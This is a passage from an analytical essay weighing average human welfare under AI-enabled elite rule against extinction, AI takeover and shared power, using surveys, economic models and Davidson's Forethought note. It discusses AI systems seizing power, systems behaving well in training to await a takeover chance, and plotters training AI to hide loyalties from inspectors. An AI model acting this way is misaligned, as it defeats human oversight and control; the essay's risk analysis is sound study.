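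The experts considered 24 risks, and each rated only those they felt qualified to judge. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. One risk was "power centralization", the concentration of power and resources in groups that own or have access to powerful AI. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance (95% confidence interval about 12% to 25%) of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as they were. The average was 11% if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

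This 18% should not be used in the worked example, although it is close to the invented 17% for repression. The survey didn't ask experts to assume that an elite already ruled, or to estimate how well people would live if one did. Its definition of power centralization could include a few companies becoming much richer, which is far milder than elite rule. The threshold for catastrophe was also quite low, at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a civilisation-scale harm such as authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might belong with harms on the scale of more than 100 million deaths.

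They also caution that people who study AI risks aren't necessarily good forecasters. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) do, and those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. For an outcome like cruelty, using 14% instead of 3% can change the expected value from positive to negative.

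A similar survey could ask people to suppose that an AI-enabled elite rules in 2100, and to divide 100 points among several ranges of average welfare. The researchers would first have to describe a neutral life, because otherwise two people who expect the same future could give different answers.

### How bad the worst suffering is

In the worked example, cruelty is less than a fifth as likely as repression but lowers the expected average by almost as much. If cruelty were ten times as bad, at −80, it would lower the average by 2.4 and outweigh everything else. The result can therefore depend heavily on an unlikely outcome that nobody has measured.

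One way to put a number on extreme suffering is to ask what people would accept in exchange for it. The top of the ladder is 8.74 points above the neutral point. Suppose someone would accept a day of the worst torture only in exchange for at least five days at the top of the ladder. The day of torture then has a value of about −44 (−8.74 × 5), just below the −42 needed to make the result negative. If she would demand a thousand days, the value is −8,740, and a 0.015% chance of cruelty is enough to make the result negative.

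Both calculations assume that everyone in the cruel world is tortured all the time. If only one person in ten is, and the others have a welfare of zero, the person making the trade would have to demand about 48 days instead of five.

Some people say they would refuse the trade whatever they were offered. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* distinguishes two reasons for refusing. You might think that no amount of happiness could make up for the worst torture. Or you might refuse even though you believe that a perfectly rational person who cared only about her own pleasure and pain would accept. In that case, your refusal reflects your fear more than the value of the trade.

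The view that no benefit could compensate for torture is difficult to combine with expected utility theory. One of the theory's axioms, continuity, implies that if an ordinary life is better than torture and worse than bliss, then a gamble between bliss and torture is better than the ordinary life when the chance of torture is small enough. People seem to accept tiny risks of agony for modest benefits, for example when they drive to see a friend. If someone rejects the axiom and gives avoiding torture absolute priority, any chance of torture outweighs every good thing in the calculation.

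Some evidence suggests that the worst pain is far worse than most people imagine. In a survey by Burish and colleagues (2021), people with cluster headaches rated the pain at 9.7 out of 10 on average, while those who had also given birth rated labour at 7.2. But the ratings don't show how many times worse one pain is than the other, or how either compares with intense pleasure.

Evolution may have made animals capable of more intense pain than pleasure. A single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while a single meal or mating rarely does as much good, so natural selection would have favored a stronger drive to avoid harm than to seek rewards. This seems plausible for human brains as they are, but it is weaker evidence about what brains could be made to feel. Rulers who could change people's moods directly might make happiness as intense as agony.

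The calculation should therefore include rare extremes of happiness too. If one percentage point of the 45% probability assigned to comfortable dependence went instead to a future in which a kind elite gave people lives worth +100, the expected average would rise by 0.97. An assessor who includes technologically enhanced torture but omits technologically enhanced happiness will get a lower expected average simply because of that omission.

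### Earlier judgements about humanity's future

People have tried to estimate the value of humanity's long-run future for decades, mostly to decide how much effort to put into preventing extinction. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that there will be so many future people that, in many situations, the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the distant future. If those people's lives were bad on average, a larger population would make the future worse.

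In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) first consider adding up the welfare of the humans and animals alive today and projecting it forward. They don't think this is a good method, because future people will have other values and much more power to act on them. After considering what those values might be, they conclude that preventing extinction is good in expectation.

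MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future*, based on people's intentions. He argues that many people try to make things better for themselves and others, but very few want bad outcomes for their own sake. He therefore thinks the best possible futures are more likely than the worst. He believes the worst would be more bad than the best would be good, but that the difference in probability matters more.

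Critics object that he compares two extremes and neglects the many futures in between. A lot of harm is also a side effect of something people want. For example, factory farms make billions of animals suffer because people want cheap meat.

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, is less optimistic. In 2022 he listed arguments on both sides, including past moral progress, past atrocities, and the possibility that suffering is easier to produce than happiness. He scored each one and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, and weakly positive 30%. He warned readers not to take the numbers very seriously. The arguments also overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice.

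None of these judgements applies directly to average human welfare under an elite. Anthis includes animals and digital minds, which may greatly outnumber humans. All three also cover every possible future, including those in which many people share power. MacAskill's asymmetry is weaker under elite rule, because only the rulers' intentions would have much effect. If one person in a hundred enjoys cruelty, the other ninety-nine can usually restrain that person in a free society, but not if that person is in charge.

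In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) turns from whether the future will be good to how good it could be. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in that series, examines how narrow a target a near-best future would be. For example, if a future's value is the product of ten factors and each reaches 80% of its best level, the future has only about 11% of its possible value, though that could still be well above zero.

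### Whether we can know anything about it

A more radical objection is that nobody can predict whether life will be good or bad thousands of years from now. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, calls the extreme version "strong axiological cluelessness" and makes the case for it roughly as follows:

1. Forecasts get worse quickly as they look further ahead. In Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of expert political judgement, accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.
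2. Estimates of the future's value often assume that the average life will be good for between 100 million and 10 billion years.
3. We have no reliable information about welfare that far ahead, so we have no reason to think a good future more likely than a bad one.
4. We should therefore treat good futures and equally bad ones as equally probable, which makes the expected value zero.

The preprint also uses Karl Popper's argument that the course of history depends on what people discover, and that nobody can know today what people will only discover later.

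The preprint describes two ways to resist the conclusion. One is to deny that we are completely ignorant. The other is to reject the rule that ignorance requires equal probabilities, or the assumption that probabilities can represent ignorance this deep.

The rule has a particular problem when applied to welfare, because knowing nothing about the distant future gives us no reason to centre our probabilities on zero welfare rather than on the middle of the ladder. With a neutral point of 1.26, centring them on the middle of the ladder gives an expected welfare of +3.74.

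Under a milder form of cluelessness, which is more probable according to the preprint, we need only allow for our uncertainty. Suppose an assessor gives 30% weight to the worked example and 70% to complete ignorance, with an expected value of zero. The result then falls from +1.03 to about +0.31. This kind of uncertainty brings the result closer to zero without changing its sign, but new reasons for pessimism could still make it negative.

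Cluelessness is also less of a problem for the first generations under an elite. We know a fair amount about what hunger, fear and torture do to people, and those effects are unlikely to change in a few decades. If the elite's rule were locked in, its first century could even be a good guide to later ones, because the changes that usually ruin long-range forecasts, such as revolutions and new ideas about how to govern, would be much rarer. It would still be difficult to forecast how the elite would treat people in that first century.

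## Comparing elite rule with extinction, AI takeover and shared power

Even if average welfare under an elite were certain to be negative, making elite rule more likely could sometimes raise expected welfare. A policy moves probability from some futures to others, so its effect depends on what elite rule would replace. If *p* is the probability of each future and *V* is its total welfare, then

change in expected welfare = (change in *p*₁) × *V*₁ + (change in *p*₂) × *V*₂ + …,

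where the changes in probability add up to zero. Suppose elite rule has a total of −4. Moving ten percentage points of probability to it from a future with a total of −10 raises expected welfare by 0.6. Now suppose elite rule has a total of +8. Moving ten points to it from a future with a total of +31 lowers expected welfare by 2.3, even though the average life under the elite is good.

### Four futures and how to rank them

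The table below compares elite rule with three alternatives. The score for elite rule comes from the worked calculation, and the score for shared power assumes that people would live as well as they do today. The figures for AI takeover are invented and describe a world where AI systems have seized power for their own ends and left a billion people alive.

| Future | People (billions) | Average ladder score | Yearly total with neutral point 1.26 (billions) | Yearly total with neutral point 2.82 (billions) |
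|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| AI takeover with survivors | 1 | 2.00 | +0.74 | −0.82 |
| Elite rule | 8 | 2.29 | +8.24 | −4.24 |
| Widely shared power | 8 | 5.14 | +31.04 | +18.56 |

On the total view, an assessor needs these measurements to rank each pair:

| Pair | What to measure | Is a neutral point needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Elite rule and shared power | How much better people live in one than in the other | Only if the populations differ |
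| Elite rule and AI takeover | The same difference, and how many people survive | Only if the populations differ |
| AI takeover and shared power | The same difference, and how many people survive | Only if the populations differ |
| Elite rule and extinction | How far the average life is from neutral | Yes |
| AI takeover and extinction | How far the average survivor's life is from neutral | Yes |
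| Shared power and extinction | How far the average life is from neutral | Yes, but only one above 5.14 would favour extinction |

People with shared power are 2.85 points better off than people under the elite, wherever the neutral point is. But elite rule is better than extinction only if the neutral point is below 2.29. For elite rule and AI takeover, the result depends on the number of survivors. The elite's subjects live slightly better than the survivors do, but with a neutral point of 2.82 the AI takeover has the higher total, because it leaves fewer people with bad lives. The two totals are equal when

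1 × (2.00 − *N*) = 8 × (2.29 − *N*), so *N* is about 2.33.

If the AI systems left all eight billion people alive, elite rule would be better by 0.29 points per person at any neutral point.

These totals leave out the wrong of killing people and the terror of dying, so a negative total under elite rule wouldn't justify causing extinction.

### Risking extinction for faster growth

Economists who compare AI futures have mostly weighed extinction against prosperity. In an early example, Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how long a society should keep using AI if each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction.

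He scores being dead as zero and uses the same welfare function as in the earlier calculation of zero consumption, with a year of life now worth six years' consumption. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors enjoy their new level of consumption for ever. The answer follows in three steps:

1. Another year of AI costs a 1% chance of losing everything. If a year of life is worth *v* years' consumption, this is like losing *v*% of consumption.
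2. The same year raises consumption by 10%.
3. Society should therefore continue until *v* reaches 10.

As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to live for and an extra dollar adds less to their welfare. How fast it rises depends on γ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. With γ = 1, *v* is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption, so consumption has to increase 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. With γ = 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, and an increase of 57% is enough.

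| γ | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Years of using AI | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a loss equivalent to 12% of consumption and a gain of only 10%, so society should stop immediately in all three cases.

The results differ so much because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, a year of life has a welfare of 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. With γ = 1 there is no ceiling, so enough wealth could justify almost any risk. Jones finds an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Extra years lose value more slowly than extra dollars, so they can justify a much larger risk even when γ is 2 or more.

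Everyone in the simple model gets the same consumption. If an elite kept all the growth, everybody else would risk extinction for nothing. Jones points out that poor people have more reason to take that risk than rich people, because extra consumption would do them more good, but that reason disappears if they won't receive any.

### Extinction as the worst possible outcome

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a wider range of futures. In the best one, AI takes over, remains devoted to human flourishing, and makes the economy grow by perhaps 30% a year. In another, people stay in charge and growth continues at 1.75%. The remaining futures involve an AI takeover followed by extinction, either immediately, at a later date, or through a risk that increases as the economy grows. They measure welfare by

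*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ),

where *C* is consumption as a multiple of subsistence and θ plays the same role as γ. With θ = 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of *C*. They then discount future welfare and add it up.

Growiec and Prettner's main result is that a planner acting for humanity should accept very little risk. With θ = 2, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the planner should allow an AI takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction is below about 1 in 100,000. With θ = 1, the planner could accept a 45% chance. Even with θ = 1, removing a 10% risk would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, so they conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

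The acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 depends on the consumption level at which welfare is zero. The published figures fit the formula only if people now consume about 47,000 times that level. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, welfare would reach zero at one dollar a year. With θ = 2, this puts present welfare at 0.99998 of its maximum, so growth can add almost nothing. If welfare instead reaches zero at a seventh of present consumption, as in Jones's model with γ = 2, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 8%, nearly 7,000 times as high.

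Discounting also has a large effect. With θ = 2, the planner would accept certain extinction 379 years after the takeover in exchange for faster growth until then. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after year 379 is worth about 1/87,000 of the whole future. People who think a life in the year 2500 matters as much as one today won't accept this.

We can't use Growiec and Prettner's model to judge whether elite rule would be better or worse than extinction. They set the welfare of the dead at zero and assume that nobody alive consumes less than subsistence, so no future in the model can be worse than extinction. They also leave out people's deliberate misuse of AI. Adding elite rule would require a welfare function that can fall below zero and depends on how rulers treat people as well as on what people consume.

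### Davidson's case that human takeover might be worse

The Forethought note that ranks human takeover below AI takeover is by Tom Davidson, who wrote it in January 2025 and called it rough. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Today's AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people, who fall far short of their own moral standards.
2. This difference comes from how each of them learned to behave. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from both. Developers can decide what to reward in AI systems, and can monitor them much more closely than anyone can monitor a person.
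3. People vary enormously in how kind they are, and those willing to take over the world are likely to be among the worst.
4. Some people hurt others out of sadism or revenge. An AI system with strange goals would have neither motive.
5. An AI system able to take over would be extremely competent, so it would be less likely to make a catastrophic mistake, for example when someone threatened it.

Davidson has doubts about several of these premises. A human ruler could get the same competence by following an AI system's advice. People who lie and bully to gain power might also stop once they had it, since they would have less to gain.

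The third premise can also count against AI, because AI systems that seize power may be worse than the average AI system. Suppose we score values, giving better ones higher scores. People's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems' scores follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, the people among them average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8. AI systems can therefore have better values on average and still produce worse rulers, because their values are harder to predict.

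Davidson thinks this understates the case for AI, because having good goals doesn't necessarily stop anyone from taking power to pursue them. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make a system accept human control, but they might still have succeeded in making it care about people.

He worries more about how developers will train future systems. Much of that training may consist of automatically scored software and research tasks, which would reward productivity rather than kindness. Systems trained mainly this way might have little interest in anything people value.

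### Replies about kindness and survival

Commenters on the Forethought note object that good behaviour is weak evidence of good values. A system clever enough to plan a takeover would behave well during training whatever its goals, to earn rewards and avoid penalties. Training would therefore fail to distinguish systems with good values from those waiting for a chance to take over. Networks also often learn something their trainers didn't intend. For example, one meant to identify tumours learned to identify the measuring rulers next to them.

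Davidson's argument is much stronger if it is easy to give AI systems the values we want, because a system that took over might then be fairly benevolent. If it is hard, an AI takeover would probably mean that developers had built a powerful system without knowing its goals.

Another objection in the Forethought discussion is that AI systems would be more likely than people to cause extinction, since hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. Someone replied that we can't be sure, because every past conqueror has needed other people, while a dictator with advanced AI might replace nearly everyone with artificial companions who were funnier, more attractive and more obedient. The objector answered that, apart from food and safety, most of what people want comes from other people, whether love or frightened submission, and that imitations might not satisfy them.

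Survival, unlike extinction, also leaves a chance that things will improve. This is a good argument for preferring a bad regime over extinction if the regime might fall. The argument is weaker if the elite has locked in its rule, and weaker still if that elite is cruel.

These replies about extinction support elite rule only if life under the elite would be better than no life. With a neutral point of 2.82, elite rule as shown in the table would have a lower welfare total than an AI takeover that left no survivors, but with a neutral point of 1.26 it would have a higher one. People who agree about the character of dictators and AI systems could therefore still disagree about which takeover to fear more, because they place the neutral point differently.

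The commenters also disagree about how much of the universe a bad ruler would spoil. One thinks a dictator's cruelty would mostly affect places he could see, because power-hungry people rarely care what happens in other galaxies. Another replies that people often have strong and ugly opinions about how strangers should live, and that a dictator who wanted to live forever might take every star's energy for himself. Neither view implies much about average welfare on Earth. Davidson might count it as a fairly good future if an AI system killed every human and then filled space with flourishing digital minds, but average human welfare would then be undefined.

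### Using an elite to prevent an AI takeover

Someone who thinks AI takeover would be far worse than elite rule might welcome a coup that prevented it. Suppose elite rule would lose only a tenth as much welfare as AI takeover, compared with shared power, and that without the coup the chance of AI takeover is 30%. A successful coup would then replace a 30% chance of losing 100 with a certain loss of 10. The expected loss would fall from 30 to 10, so the coup would look beneficial. In general, raising the probability of elite rule is worthwhile on these assumptions if

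share of the displaced probability that comes from AI takeover > (loss from elite rule) ÷ (loss from AI takeover).

The arithmetic is right, but the 30% is probably too high. To succeed, the plotters would need AI systems that seized power and then handed it over as instructed. If AI systems were that obedient, an AI takeover would have been less likely without the coup, so in most cases the coup would replace shared power. If the true share were 5%, the coup would replace an expected loss of 5 with a loss of 10.

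This reply can be disputed. Disloyal AI systems might use a human figurehead for a while and remove him later, so their apparent obedience would prove little. But then the coup would only have postponed the AI takeover. A coup in one country could also leave AI companies elsewhere still cutting corners to win an international race.

Attempting a coup could also make an AI takeover more likely. The plotters might train AI systems to hide their loyalties from inspectors, put poorly tested systems in control of weapons, and follow AI-written plans they didn't fully understand. Many precautions against a coup, such as protecting models from theft and auditing them for hidden loyalties, also make an AI takeover harder, so it is often unnecessary to choose which danger to reduce.

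The assumption that elite rule is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover is even more questionable. For that to be true if AI takeover means extinction, people under the elite would have to keep 90% of the welfare they would have had with shared power. In the table, with a neutral point of 1.26, they keep 27%. Elite rule is then 73% as bad as extinction, so a coup would be worthwhile only if more than 73% of its probability came from AI takeover rather than shared power. With a neutral point of 2.82, elite rule is worse than extinction, so no share would be large enough. Anyone planning a coup would also have a reason to overestimate the risk of AI takeover.

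### Whether futures are either excellent or nearly worthless

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects the assumption, which it calls Dichotomy, that every future is either excellent or nearly worthless. If that assumption were true, an assessor could rank policies by their chance of leading to an excellent future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a similar rule of thumb, Maxipok, under which people acting for the general good should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

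The paper imagines governments deciding whether to form a world government after terrorists have acquired the means to kill everyone. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for ever. Maxipok favours the world government. To see what the rule misses, let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the value of the future if we do. A policy then changes the expected value by

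(*P*new − *P*old) × *K*old + *P*new × (*K*new − *K*old).

If the future without a world government is worth 100, forming one adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 from safety and subtracts 1 × 5 = 5 from worse government, for a net effect of −4.

One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation would improve until it was close to the best possible. People with more wealth than they could spend on themselves might devote nearly all the rest to doing good. *Beyond Existential Risk* counters that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. He might also spend his fortune on temples to his god. His rule could be anything from nearly the best possible to the worst.

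Dichotomy might also be true if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than the alternatives, since a civilisation that used its resources any other way would achieve almost nothing by comparison. The paper takes no position on this, but says that different groups might control different parts of space. If a third of those groups used their resources in the best way, the future would have about a third of its possible value. Sharing an elite's power slightly more widely might therefore improve the future a lot without preventing any catastrophe.

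A third defence of Dichotomy holds that there is a limit to how good the world can be, and that most civilisations that survive would come close to it. But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Telescopes and physics suggest that our descendants could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system is close to the upper limit of value, then filling all of those systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as that solar system is good. Even a chance slightly above 1 in 10²² of such a future would give humanity's survival a negative expected value. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as a problem for the defence, which is meant to support preventing extinction but would instead favour it.

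Less extreme numbers can also change the case for preventing extinction first. Suppose that if humanity survives, it will have either shared power or elite rule, with *e* as the probability of elite rule. With a neutral point of 2.82, survival has a positive expected value per person when

2.32 × (1 − *e*) − 0.53*e* > 0, so *e* must be below about 81%.

If the elite were certain to be cruel, average welfare under their rule were −8, and the neutral point were 1.26, the limit would be about 33%. Below these limits, preventing extinction still does some good, but making elite rule less likely could do more. With a neutral point of 2.82 and *e* at 50%, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds about 0.009 to expected welfare per person. Moving one percentage point from elite rule to shared power adds 0.0285, about three times as much.

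These comparisons assume that people can still influence who will hold power. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, and warns that lock-in could begin with a regime that looked temporary. A dictator secure for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and advanced AI might arrive in time to make his rule permanent. The paper therefore recommends delaying irreversible decisions, writing expiry dates into major international treaties, and preventing any one country or company from controlling advanced AI.
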